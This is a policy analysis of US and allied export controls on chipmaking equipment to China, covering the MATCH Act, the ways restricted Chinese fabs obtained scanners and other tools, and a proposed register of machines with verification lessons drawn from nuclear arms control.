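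The House version sets a longer deadline but is stricter in at least one respect. It imposes American controls unless officials certify that all the allied suppliers have complied. The Senate version requires officials to certify, separately for each country that has not complied, that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a confrontation could perhaps decline to certify this, although the bill doesn't specify what would happen then.

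The change on cryogenic etching matters mainly for memory, because chilling the wafer during etching helps to cut the deep, narrow holes in flash memory. The Senate bill would put all cryogenic etching equipment under the countrywide control, while the House substitute drops the explicit ban. The substitute's countrywide prohibition still covers immersion DUV and everything under two broad entries on the American control list, which include many other types of chipmaking equipment. Tom's Hardware therefore overstated the change when it concluded that immersion DUV was the only equipment left under a countrywide prohibition.

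The substitute is harder to follow than the Senate bill on immersion DUV because it never uses the term. It cites a control-list entry for lithography and then removes one of that entry's technical conditions. Its apparent purpose, like the first draft's, is to cover immersion scanners regardless of their overlay accuracy.

The substitute leaves out Huawei and Hua Hong, but it still covers any advanced fab in China that belongs to a Chinese company, including any they own. For these two companies, the substitute differs most from the Senate bill on older fabs, which the Senate bill would cover by name. The substitute covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by referring to an earlier defence law, but only where American end-use or end-user controls already applied to them on 1 January 2026.

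The texts also differ in how they would respond to Chinese progress. Each defines critical equipment partly as equipment that China cannot make in comparable quality and large enough volume. The Senate bill specifies that Chinese production would have to meet 75% of demand from China and the other restricted countries, and that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would have to regard the Chinese machine as at least as good a choice as the market leader's. But the bill applies this test as of the day it becomes law. The House substitute has no such date, so its annual reviews could take account of new Chinese machines. Both versions would keep a minimum list of equipment under control regardless of what China can make.

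### The bill's status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the substitute 36 to 8 in April 2026. As of early December, the bill had not become law on its own, and its supporters were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that almost always passes.

In June, Michael Baumgartner, the MATCH Act's House sponsor, filed its text with the committee that decides which amendments reach the House floor (U.S. House of Representatives, draft, 2026). In July, the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). The Congressional Record for 13 July lists a Senate amendment by Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim, two of the MATCH Act's sponsors, which Amuse on X identifies as the Senate's defence-bill version of MATCH. The Senate ordered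 it to "lie on the table", which at this stage means only that senators had filed it for possible consideration.

On 12 November, three Republican committee chairmen in the House called on Congress to pass MATCH through the defence bill. The office of Ricketts, a sponsor of MATCH, said on 25 November that it expected this to happen (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). But White House officials reportedly want the bill to cover only machines that make advanced chips, and have raised this with staff in Congress. That change would bring back the problem of telling apart different uses of the same scanner.

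The Dutch government had formally rejected the bill by mid-November, calling its reach beyond American borders "unacceptable". Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands was focused on preventing the bill's passage. Five days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). European governments also have commercial objections, since ASML earns a substantial part of its revenue in China.

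Even if the bill passes, the American administration might not implement it. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, described implementation as the administration's choice, according to TV3's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*, a Lithuanian report on the same meeting. But both texts say that the Commerce Department "shall" issue regulations once their conditions are met, so the administration would have less choice than he implied. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

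### What a licence application tells the government

A licence application to BIS already contains much of what a register would need for its first entry. The exporter gives the item's description, control-list number, quantity and value. It also names the buyer, any intermediaries and the end user, and explains how the end user plans to use the item. For larger licensed shipments to China, the exporter usually also needs a statement about the end user from China's Ministry of Commerce. BIS can attach conditions to the licence, and exporters must keep their records for five years.

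But this information covers only a planned delivery, not whether SMIC later moves the scanner to another building, lends it to a partner or starts using it for 7 nm chips. American rules can require a new licence for a transfer inside China or a change of use, but BIS will learn of either only if the holder applies for a licence, someone reports it or an inspector finds out. Inspectors need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit.

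Even that duty may not apply to the NXT:1980i, because the machine was exported under a Dutch licence and may never have been subject to American rules. The Dutch authorities hold the application for that licence, so the records of China's scanners are split among the governments that licensed them. Machines exported before a licence was required may not appear in any of these records.

The MATCH Act would not fill the gap, because it would require officials to give Congress annual lists of restricted facilities and critical types of equipment, but not of individual machines. Its servicing rules might even reduce what outsiders know. ASML's engineers learn which scanners are running, and where, when they visit fabs to maintain them. If the US government refused every servicing licence for a fab, those visits would stop.

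## How restricted chipmakers have still obtained equipment

Chinese chipmakers that the United States has tried to cut off still buy American, Dutch and Japanese machines, and most of the purchases on record were legal. These companies may get equipment that officials meant to deny them because the rules allowed the sale, because a seller broke the rules and the authorities acted too late, or because outsiders don't know where a machine is or who really uses it. Registration by itself can solve only the last of these problems.

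| Route | Main example | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Models left off the control lists | ASML's sales of the NXT:1980i to China | A rule allowed the sale |
| Affiliates and new companies | Lam Research's sales to firms not yet on a list | A rule allowed the sale, partly because officials lacked information about the buyers |
| A subsidiary abroad | Applied Materials' shipments through South Korea | Weak enforcement |
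| Uncontrolled parts | Components for Chinese toolmakers | A rule allowed the sale |
| Machines bought for older chips | SMIC's connected fabs | Missing information |

### What the toolmakers told Congress

The fullest figures come from findings that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published in October 2025. Over 11 months, the committee collected sales data from ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron for 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It also studied Chinese company records. The committee assumed that the toolmakers' figures were accurate and did not look for illegal activity, so its findings show how much equipment was sold within the rules and do not measure smuggling.

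Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in 2024, which was 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022. State-owned firms, which the committee defines as at least 50.1% government-owned, accounted for 69% of the Chinese total, or about $26 billion. State ownership matters because American lists name companies one by one, so an owner with several chipmakers can buy through one that is not listed.

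The committee calls a company restricted if it, or a known affiliate, is on any of three American lists. Only the Entity List requires export licences; the other two deal with investment and military ties. Even on this broad definition, the five toolmakers sold only about $5 billion of equipment in 2024 to companies that were restricted at the time, roughly 13% of their sales to China. But four of the five earned 45% of their Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024 from companies that were restricted by February 2025. Many buyers had therefore equipped their fabs before Washington listed them.

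Each toolmaker told the committee that it complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. Some said sales had surged because customers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023, so they shipped a backlog of Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022 instead. China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 36% in 2024 to 24% in the first quarter of 2025, which is consistent with a backlog clearing but also with Chinese buyers having stockpiled ahead of new rules.

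### Models left off the lists

After the Netherlands began requiring export licenses for ASML's newer immersion scanners in 2023, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i dropped to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which needed no Dutch license until September 2024, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China's share of ASML's immersion sales, by number of machines, rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres use the 2024 share to estimate that Chinese companies bought close to 90 immersion scanners, worth $5–7 billion, of the 129 that ASML sold worldwide that year.

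The rules allowed these sales. ASML knew what it was selling and to whom, and the American licence requirement for the NXT:1980i applied only to advanced fabs. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) argues for closing this gap with a countrywide ban. Fedasiuk and Torres would also base the controls on what a scanner can do rather than on the buyer's stated use. The lists already use technical cut-offs such as overlay, so this would largely mean setting them lower.

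ASML, however, told the committee that making 3 to 5 nm chips with older immersion scanners would also require advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that the yield "would likely be economically unjustifiable". The economics may not deter SMIC. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%, and say that SMIC and Huawei have been willing to absorb such costs. ASML's answer also doesn't cover 7 nm chips, which SMIC already sells.

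Differences between American and allied rules also let foreign toolmakers supply buyers on the American lists. In 2024, ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to companies that were already restricted, and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion. The two companies' sales to such buyers had more than tripled since 2022. The three American toolmakers together sold $786 million to restricted companies in 2024. The committee says their sales fell by 56% over the same period, but it describes them as roughly steady in a footnote, so the American trend is uncertain. The committee does not accuse any of the five toolmakers of breaking the law.

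The Dutch and Japanese governments corresponded privately with the committee through their ambassadors. The Dutch government prefers case-by-case licensing. In October 2024, the committee's leaders wrote to both governments, praising their cooperation but warning that controls would lose their effect if each update took a year or more.

The US government also approved sales to SMIC itself. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were still pending or sent back without a decision. Over a similar period, another toolmaker made 66 applications, of which BIS approved 39 and refused five. Of the applications it decided, BIS approved 83% and 89% respectively. The committee's data did not identify the machines, but the committee thought they were very unlikely to be advanced. A register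 would have recorded these deliveries but not stopped them, because BIS had licensed them.

Changing a technical definition can have the same effect as leaving a machine off a list. The 2022 American controls covered the memory chips CXMT was making. In 2023 BIS changed how it measured the chips' features, which put CXMT's unchanged process just outside the limit, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). BIS's current definition uses other measures, including the area of each memory cell.

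### Affiliates and new companies

Lam Research earned 29% of its Chinese revenue from already restricted companies in 2023, and 7% a year later. Over the same period, the share from all companies that the US government had restricted by February 2025 rose from 39% to 59%, or from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The share from companies that were not yet restricted but would be by February 2025 therefore rose from about 10% to about 52%.

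The committee suggests that Lam "may have shifted" sales from restricted companies to substitutes. The figures fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if new Chinese fabs had reached the stage of buying equipment. Applied Materials also continued to supply SMIC affiliates that BIS had not listed.

Three of the newer companies, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. BIS added them to the Entity List in December 2024. The committee believes all three work with Huawei. The city of Shenzhen owns SwaySure and Pengxinxu through a holding company, which also owns Pengxinwei (PXW), a chipmaker that BIS listed in 2022, and the chipmaking equipment maker SiCarrier.

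Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, after spending almost nothing in 2022. This would make the network the world's fourth-largest buyer. American companies were supplying more than half of the equipment. The estimate depends on which companies count as part of the network, and this is a matter of judgement for those Huawei doesn't formally own.

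Satellite images from Patel and colleagues show Pengjin High-Tech building a cleanroom across the street from PXW. Pengjin was not on the US Entity List, so it could import nearly all the equipment that American rules denied to PXW. Another new fab stands next to one of SMIC's. Patel and colleagues think it absurd to expect neighbouring companies to share nothing, but the images show only that the buildings are close together.

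Part of the problem is that officials may not know at first who is behind a new chipmaker. But Bloomberg had reported on Huawei's network in 2023, and the committee's leaders named SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn in a letter to the Commerce Department two months before BIS listed them. Before the listing, American toolmakers could sell to them without the licences that the Entity List requires. A register of machines would have shown what these companies were buying, but not who controlled them.

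The BIS rule on affiliates, now suspended, would have helped only in part. It covers companies that are at least 50% owned by a listed company. SwaySure and Pengxinxu are owned by a state holding company, not Huawei, so the rule would probably not have covered them unless BIS had also listed the holding company.

### Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary

On 25 September 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Applied Materials by letter that it needed a licence to send certain equipment to SMIC. In December, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the requirement to everything under American jurisdiction. Between March 2021 and June 2022, Applied Materials sent SMIC the main parts of 54 ion implanters without a licence. It attempted two other shipments, one in November 2020 and one in July 2022. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied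 Materials Korea* values the 56 completed and attempted shipments at about $126 million.

The company had shipped this equipment to SMIC directly from its factory in Massachusetts. In spring 2020, it began planning to move part of the work to South Korea in case the US government restricted customers such as SMIC, and it sped up the move after the BIS letter. Production for SMIC still began in Massachusetts, but a South Korean subsidiary did the final assembly and testing.

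Applied Materials' trade compliance staff concluded that this work made the equipment foreign and that it therefore no longer needed an American licence. They relied on "substantial transformation", a test from customs law that is not in the export rules. BIS held that the equipment was still American because production had started in the United States and nearly all the parts had come from there. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block when an order passed their test.

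Applied Materials (2026) attributes the violations to a misunderstanding of the regulations. BIS accepts in its order that the staff misunderstood them, but also describes strong commercial pressure. The company was applying for licences at the same time and feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors during the wait. The company put its ion implanter sales to SMIC at $112–150 million a year and the total cost of losing SMIC at more than $1 billion a year. SMIC told the company that implanters were the bottleneck in expanding one of its fabs.

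Applied Materials admitted the violations and agreed to pay $252.5 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) that this was twice the value of the goods, which is the most the law allows, and the second-highest penalty it had ever imposed. The company must also complete two audits, and it faces a three-year export ban if it doesn't pay or complete them. The compliance staff and senior managers responsible no longer work there.

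Even so, the penalty was about 1% of the company's 2022 revenue and no more than a quarter of what it had feared losing in a single year. BIS announced the settlement more than three and a half years after the last delivery, and the fine and audits do not remove the implanters from SMIC's fabs.

The sales were already illegal, so the main failures were the company's compliance and slow enforcement. A register might have exposed the sales sooner if officials had compared SMIC's new machines with the licences they had issued. But the register would have had to include more than scanners. The equipment for each delivered implanter was worth about $2.2 million on average, a small fraction of the price of an immersion scanner.

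Selling equipment from factories abroad was sometimes legal. In 2024, Patel and colleagues described an advanced etching chamber that Lam Research could not ship to China from the United States but could legally sell from its factory in Malaysia, even to an advanced Chinese fab, provided no Americans were involved. BIS narrowed this legal gap that December with its foreign direct product rule for equipment.

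### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

Export controls on complete machines can leave their components unrestricted. Ball told a House subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) that American and allied companies could still sell China some parts of EUV machines. The select committee found that toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies. A Chinese firm that can buy from the same suppliers therefore has much less to develop itself.

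Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. SiCarrier, one of the most ambitious, recently raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of one subsidiary. Another subsidiary, Yuliangsheng, has reportedly built a prototype DUV scanner that SMIC is testing. But the gap in the rules is better documented than its effect, because neither Ball nor the committee shows how much of this progress came from imported parts.

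Controls on parts probably work best where there is only one good supplier. ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if it went without Zeiss's lenses and mirrors for long. According to the committee, Chinese toolmakers lack optics of that quality and have had to try less efficient designs.

Fedasiuk and Torres consider the objection that China could get around stricter controls on complete scanners by buying the components separately through other countries and assembling them at home. They accept the risk but think assembling a scanner is much harder than buying one, so they would control whole machines first and add the most important parts later.

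Imported machines can help Chinese toolmakers even if nobody takes them apart. Patel and colleagues say that fabs often place a Chinese machine beside its foreign equivalent, run the same experiments on both, and use the foreign machine's results to calibrate the Chinese one. A register could still correctly list the foreign machine at its approved address. Preventing this practice would require limiting the original sale or how the fab may use the machine.

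### Machines bought for older chips

Ball told the subcommittee that once NXT:1980i scanners reach China, their buyers either stockpile them or divert them to advanced production lines. The committee says only that Chinese companies "could be diverting" them. Neither says how many machines have been diverted.

The most specific evidence concerns two SMIC fabs connected by an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One is on the Entity List and makes advanced chips, including AI processors. The other officially makes only older chips and could import equipment that the listed fab could not. Patel and colleagues argue that the two work as a single fab and probably share machines. The layout makes this a reasonable inference, but they do not document any wafer crossing to use a restricted machine.

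SMIC's 7 nm chips don't prove diversion either, because SMIC may have made them with scanners it bought before the controls. CNAS says other restricted companies may also be using machines they bought before the controls, but that some may have obtained machines illegally from unrestricted companies. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC was testing a scanner designed for 28 nm chips for use in making 7 nm chips. That scanner may be Yuliangsheng's prototype, in which case the test isn't evidence of what happened to imported machines.

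The main cause here is that governments have no routine way to check what happens to a machine after delivery. A reliable register of locations would show if SMIC moved a scanner from an older fab to an advanced one. But connected fabs can instead send wafers to the scanner without changing its location, and detecting that would take inspections or production records.

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised concerns that a complete ASML EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied that any had, according to *US Probes Whether ASML's Advanced Chip Machine Ended Up In China* (2026), a news summary based on a Bloomberg report. ASML has sold so few EUV machines that governments could list every one and check that each is where it was recorded to be. Without such a list, outsiders have little evidence beyond Lutnick's concerns and ASML's denial.

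## What a register of chipmaking equipment would record and catch

The dispute over whether an EUV machine reached China depends on a list that only ASML has. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), the company counts 314 EUV machines in use and 26 retired, none of them in China. ASML says it gets an alert when a machine loses its connection, and that customers cannot move one without its involvement. American officials doubt this account, but no government has published its own list to compare with ASML's.

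A register would give officials such a list and extend it to machines that are harder to track than EUV scanners. Nobody seems to have published a complete design, but several proposals contain parts of one, mostly within schemes for tracking chips.

### The nearest published designs

In 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* described an international registry of AI chips. The registry was one of many options in the paper, which its authors did not all support. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report transfers of cutting-edge AI chips to a shared ledger. Auditors could then look for chips that were unaccounted for and establish who was liable. Each chip would need a physical identifier, and the paper leaves open how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip.

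Chipmaking machines are much easier to identify than AI chips. Chipmakers make millions of AI chips a year, all of them easy to carry. ASML sells only a few hundred lithography systems a year, and a serial number is enough to identify each one.

The "global compute supply registry" that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would record chips, not the machines that make them. Chipmakers and fabs would register their facilities with an international body and report how many high-performance chips they made, the chips' specifications, and where the chips went. Inspectors would compare these reports with the fabs' output logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies. The registry would not itself restrict trade, but governments would use it to decide whom to investigate and which export licences to refuse. If SMIC took part, other governments would learn how many AI processors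 it claimed to have made, but not which scanners it had used to make them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a separate register for critical equipment. Besides EUV scanners, it would cover ion implanters, inspection tools, the optics and lasers inside lithography machines, and the equipment for making and packaging high-bandwidth memory. Barcodes or radio tags would identify physical parts. A firm that failed to declare a transfer, or whose inventory didn't match the register, could lose access to regulated parts. The register would track equipment as it changes hands, but the proposal describes no entry for what a machine makes, which is the most important entry for a scanner that can print either car chips or AI processors.

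*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) comes closer. An appendix sketches a treaty under which governments would tell an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifiers of all cutting-edge AI chips "and of the machines that make them". Baker does not recommend the treaty as policy, but uses it to show that such reports could be checked, mainly with methods that have already worked for nuclear weapons.

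Most of the appendix is about cheating. A fab might declare its machines honestly but understate what they produce. Inspectors could detect this by putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, watching the fab's purchases of materials, and monitoring everything that leaves the site. A fab might also hide extra machines in a declared building, so inspectors would compare the building with its plans to find secret rooms. To find an undeclared fab, governments would rely on satellites and spies, suppliers' sales records, and the right to inspect a suspicious site at short notice.

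*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes controls that go well beyond registration. A central body would have to authorise and track every sale or transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even between two companies in the same country. If inspectors could not track a fab's output, the fab would have to stop making AI chips.

### What the register would record

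A workable register would have to combine these proposals and fill the gaps between them. The version described here does both, but no government or researcher has proposed its particular choice of machines, entries and deadlines.

The register would start with EUV and immersion DUV scanners, because few companies make them and SMIC's 7 nm chips depend on the immersion type. Officials could then add the deposition, etching, implantation and inspection machines that advanced chips need, along with equipment for high-bandwidth memory, because a fab cannot finish a wafer without these other machines. Doing so would make the register much harder to maintain. ASML's yearly sales would add a manageable number of entries, but a fab holds hundreds of machines, and an office that tried to track all of them would probably do it badly.

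Each entry would need:

- the serial number, manufacturer and model
- upgrades since delivery, because better alignment can move a scanner across a control-list threshold
- the legal owner, the company that operates the machine, and whoever controls both
- the building and production line where it stands
- the declared use, including the node and type of chip
- the export licence, if there was one, and the company that services the machine

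The entry on control matters because, with buyers such as SwaySure and Pengxinxu, an accurate company name would have told officials little.

After the first entry, the register depends on people to report changes. Where possible, two parties should report each change separately, so that neither can hide it alone.

| Event | Who reports it | What could expose a false or missing report |
|---|---|---|
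| Sale or lease | Seller and buyer | Customs papers, export licence |
| Installation | Manufacturer and fab | Engineers' installation records |
| Move | Fab, 30 days in advance | Lost connection, service visit to a new address |
| Resale | Old and new owner | Spare-part orders from an unexpected company |
| Major upgrade | Fab and service company | Software version, deliveries of new modules |
| Change of use | Fab | Production records, purchases of masks and materials |
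| Scrapping | Owner and dismantling company | Later orders for parts for the same serial number |

Who runs the register depends on its purpose. To keep China behind, the Dutch, Japanese and American licensing authorities could pool their records and require exporters to report. Chinese fabs would have to supply updates as a condition of buying equipment. To verify compliance with an international agreement, an international body would have to hold the records.

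Either way, few people should be able to read the whole register. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that a regulator holding detailed reports on AI computing would attract commercial and government spies, and that even staff who later joined a competitor could do damage. A list of every advanced production line in the world would carry the same risks. Inspectors could see the complete entry for the site they were visiting, other governments could see locations and machine counts, and the public could see national totals.

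### How officials would check the entries

The company that services a scanner probably has the best independent evidence about it, because its engineers know where the scanner is, what condition it is in, and which parts it has needed. If a fab ordered a replacement light source for a scanner it claimed to have scrapped, comparing the order with the register would show that the claim was false. A gap in servicing is harder to interpret, because the fab may have moved the machine, put it in storage, or hired a cheaper service company.

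ASML's reported alerts and limits on relocation would make unreported moves harder to hide, but those claims are about EUV machines and may not apply to every immersion DUV scanner. When a machine loses its connection, a network fault, a repair and a theft could all look the same for the first few hours.

ASML may also be able to switch off an EUV machine remotely. Bangkok Post's *taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, which carries a Bloomberg report, cites unnamed people who say the company can do this as part of its regular servicing and updates. American officials had been asking what would happen to TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to TNW (2024), the shutdown could work through the software updates that keep the machines running, and ASML declined to comment. If so, a customer might avoid the shutdown by refusing updates, although the machine would gradually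 become harder to run. A remote switch can be used to punish a violation only after someone has noticed it.

A tracking device would depend less on the manufacturer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check roughly where an AI chip is by having it reply to signals from servers around the world. The time a reply takes limits how far the chip can be from the server. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because they can then send replies from somewhere else. A similar device could go on a scanner, which has plenty of room for one and seldom moves. But a government that wanted to falsify the scanner's location would have good engineers and months alone with the machine to try to extract the key.

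Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors need no new technology to visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The same is true of counting and monitoring the machines in a fab. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could also estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. If a 28 nm plant has ten scanners but reports output that would need only six, inspectors can ask how the other four are being used.

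That paper also argues that inspectors who found EUV scanners at a site could tell fairly easily what kinds of chips it could make. The absence of EUV scanners wouldn't reliably show what a site can't make. An inspector who found none at SMIC might wrongly conclude that the fab couldn't make 7 nm chips.

Satellite images can reveal a new cleanroom or an unexplained extension beside a restricted fab, as SemiAnalysis showed with Pengjin's plant in Shenzhen. ASML cites the size and weight of an EUV machine as one reason nobody could have moved one secretly, according to IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026). Satellite images can't show whether a machine inside a building is running or what it prints.

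### A scanner declared for 28 nm chips

Suppose a Chinese chipmaker buys an NXT:1980i scanner and registers it for a 28 nm line making car chips. This isn't suspicious, since China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, according to Hindustan Times. A year later, the company decides to use the scanner for 7 nm AI processors. It can move the scanner to an advanced fab or bring the wafers to the scanner.

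Moving a scanner is the easier case to catch. The company is supposed to give 30 days' notice. If it says nothing, the register is wrong from the day the scanner leaves, but officials may not know for some time. The scanner needs careful recalibration at its new site, probably with ASML's help, so the visiting engineers would see that the address didn't match the register. If the company managed without them, the move could go undetected until the next inspection.

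At linked fabs like SMIC's, the advanced fab could use another fab's scanner for a few hours every night. If the scanner isn't moved, its registered serial number, owner and address would all remain correct, and only its declared use would be false. To prove that, inspectors would need the scanner's production logs, the masks it had used, or wafers taken from the line. They might also notice that the other fab was producing fewer 28 nm chips than its machines should allow.

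The delays below are rough estimates that assume one routine inspection a year.

| Evidence | If the scanner moved | If the fab reused it in place | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | A warning, if the model reports one | Nothing | Hours or days |
| Service visit | Wrong address | Perhaps unusual logs or wear | Weeks or months |
| Spare-part orders | Possibly a new delivery address | A weak hint from higher use | Months |
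| Routine inspection | Empty space where the scanner stood | Proof, if inspectors can read production records | Up to a year |
| 7 nm chips on sale | Proof that someone made them, but not on which machine | The same | At least several months |

Detection in the last row is slow because a wafer can take four months or more to pass through a fab. By the time an analyst opens a new Huawei processor and finds 7 nm circuits, the scanner has already been working on later batches.

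An annual inspection would find this kind of violation only after much of the damage was done. Suppose, for illustration, that the borrowed scanner time is enough for 1,000 finished wafers a month. About sixty processors the size of an H100 fit on a wafer, and Hindustan Times reports an industry estimate that only about 40% of the chips work when fabs use older scanners for advanced chips. That leaves 24 good processors per wafer, or 24,000 a month. If each wafer takes four months, the fab would have finished about 192,000 processors by the end of the first year, with more in production. Each would be weaker than an H100, and the fab would need enough memory to go with them. Even so, inspectors would need to check scanners every few months, or have cameras and instruments in place between visits.

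### If the host state refuses inspectors

If the register shows a mismatch and inspectors ask to visit, China could refuse. Nuclear inspectors have repeatedly faced such refusals, and Baker has compiled what happened in those cases.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material and where they keep it. IAEA inspectors measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and install surveillance equipment. These inspections have worked very well at declared sites. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the standard inspection agreement.

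The standard agreement concentrated on what states had declared, and inspectors repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities. When the IAEA became suspicious, it could ask questions or request a special inspection, but in practice it needed credible evidence of a violation before it could demand one. Syria and Iran left some of its questions unanswered, which raised suspicion but did not prove a violation. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments agreed to the Additional Protocol, which makes it much easier to inspect suspect sites.

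Inspectors also seldom found the secret sites themselves. The IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four states, and in three of them it began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. A chipmaking register would probably need similar tips. Scher and Thiergart also suggest whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which could be useful in a fab because many employees would know if a 28 nm scanner was being used for something other than 28 nm chips.

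The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer match for tracking scanners than uranium accounting is, because missiles, like scanners, are large and can be counted one by one. Under the stricter treaties, each side reported the number, type and location of its restricted weapons, and the other side checked with satellites and site visits. Baker reports no known major failures by the strongest of these systems. They could still be slow. The United States accused Russia of building a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty about five years after development began. Baker thinks this was probably soon enough, because Russia had not yet gained a substantial advantage. Five years of undetected chip production would be far more useful to a violator. Violations would also be harder to identify than with a banned missile, because owning a scanner is allowed and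 only using it to make prohibited chips breaks the rules.

These are precedents for tracking materials and weapons. Al Ramiah and colleagues add another, the American rules that make companies trace tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold through their supply chains. The precedents show that governments and companies can keep such records, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could police how a factory uses a machine it legitimately owns.

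Without a treaty, the supplier countries could respond to a refusal mainly by withholding the next machine, part or service visit. That threat has some force while the fab still depends on ASML, but none if a law such as the MATCH Act has already ended servicing there. Governments would therefore have to choose between cutting off maintenance now as a sanction and continuing it so that they keep a source of information and something to threaten to withdraw. Cutting it off could also permanently end access to the records. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, expects the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company that could hire ASML's local staff. Aishengna would then have the service data and little reason to share it with the Dutch government.

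### The objections to a register

A register would not stop a sale, especially one that officials have licensed, but it would help officials make better licensing decisions by showing them what happened to earlier deliveries. They could refuse new equipment to a company that cannot account for its old equipment, and hold the last registered owner responsible for a missing machine. A register should therefore supplement licensing, because on its own it would be an expensive way to list equipment without controlling who gets it.

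Hundreds of relevant machines are already in China, and some arrived before anyone needed a licence. But the makers know who bought them, and the House select committee has already obtained sales data from the makers. Their records would provide a starting list for the register, with original buyers and delivery addresses. Finding out where each machine is now would require service records and the owners' cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly expect most existing AI chips to enter a treaty's records through declarations when countries join, leaving inspectors to look for the remainder. The remainder should be smaller for scanners, because they are harder to lose track of.

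Chinese toolmakers are a more serious problem. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that their share of chipmaking-equipment sales in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. IO+ cites a Reuters report that Chinese scientists, helped by former ASML engineers, have built a prototype EUV machine. None of these companies has to report anything to the Netherlands or the United States. An export register might record the foreign parts they buy, but it would cover less of China's capacity as they buy fewer of them. A treaty could require Beijing to declare domestic machines and allow inspectors to look for undeclared ones in factories, but only if China signed it.

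Chipmakers would object that the register exposes trade secrets. Fab locations are no secret, and the nuclear record suggests that governments can tolerate a good deal of disclosure. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But a list of machines by production line could show a competitor how much capacity a company is adding and for which products. Production logs are more sensitive, since they could reveal how the company achieves its yield. Restricting who sees the entries would protect the list better than the logs, because someone from outside the company has to read the logs.

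This is a problem because production logs are also the best evidence that a fab has reused a scanner without moving it. Inspectors might accept a narrower record, such as the number of exposures per wafer, which could point to multi-patterning without disclosing the circuit. It is unclear whether that record would be reliable if the fab controls the scanner's software. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, so a register could begin with serial numbers and addresses and add production data once companies trusted it. Until then, the owner of the 28 nm scanner would have a good reason to leave it in place and move the wafers instead.

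## Controls on equipment compared with controls on AI chips

Governments can also limit AI computing power by restricting the chips themselves. The United States restricts both chips and chipmaking equipment, and BIS described its October 2023 rules as limiting China's ability to buy advanced chips as well as to make them. The main practical difference is that there are far more chips to track than machines.

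The table uses lithography scanners because they make the strongest case for controlling equipment. Smaller machines, such as ion implanters, fall somewhere in between.

| | Lithography scanners | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in a year | 48 EUV and 279 DUV machines (ASML, 2025) | About 7 million (US companies' plans for 2026) |
| Price | About €240 million for EUV; well over €41 million for immersion DUV | About $25,000 for an H100 |
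| Size | An EUV machine fills 40 shipping containers | Eight chips typically share one server |
| Sellers | One for EUV, two for immersion DUV | A few chip designers, but many server makers, distributors and resellers |
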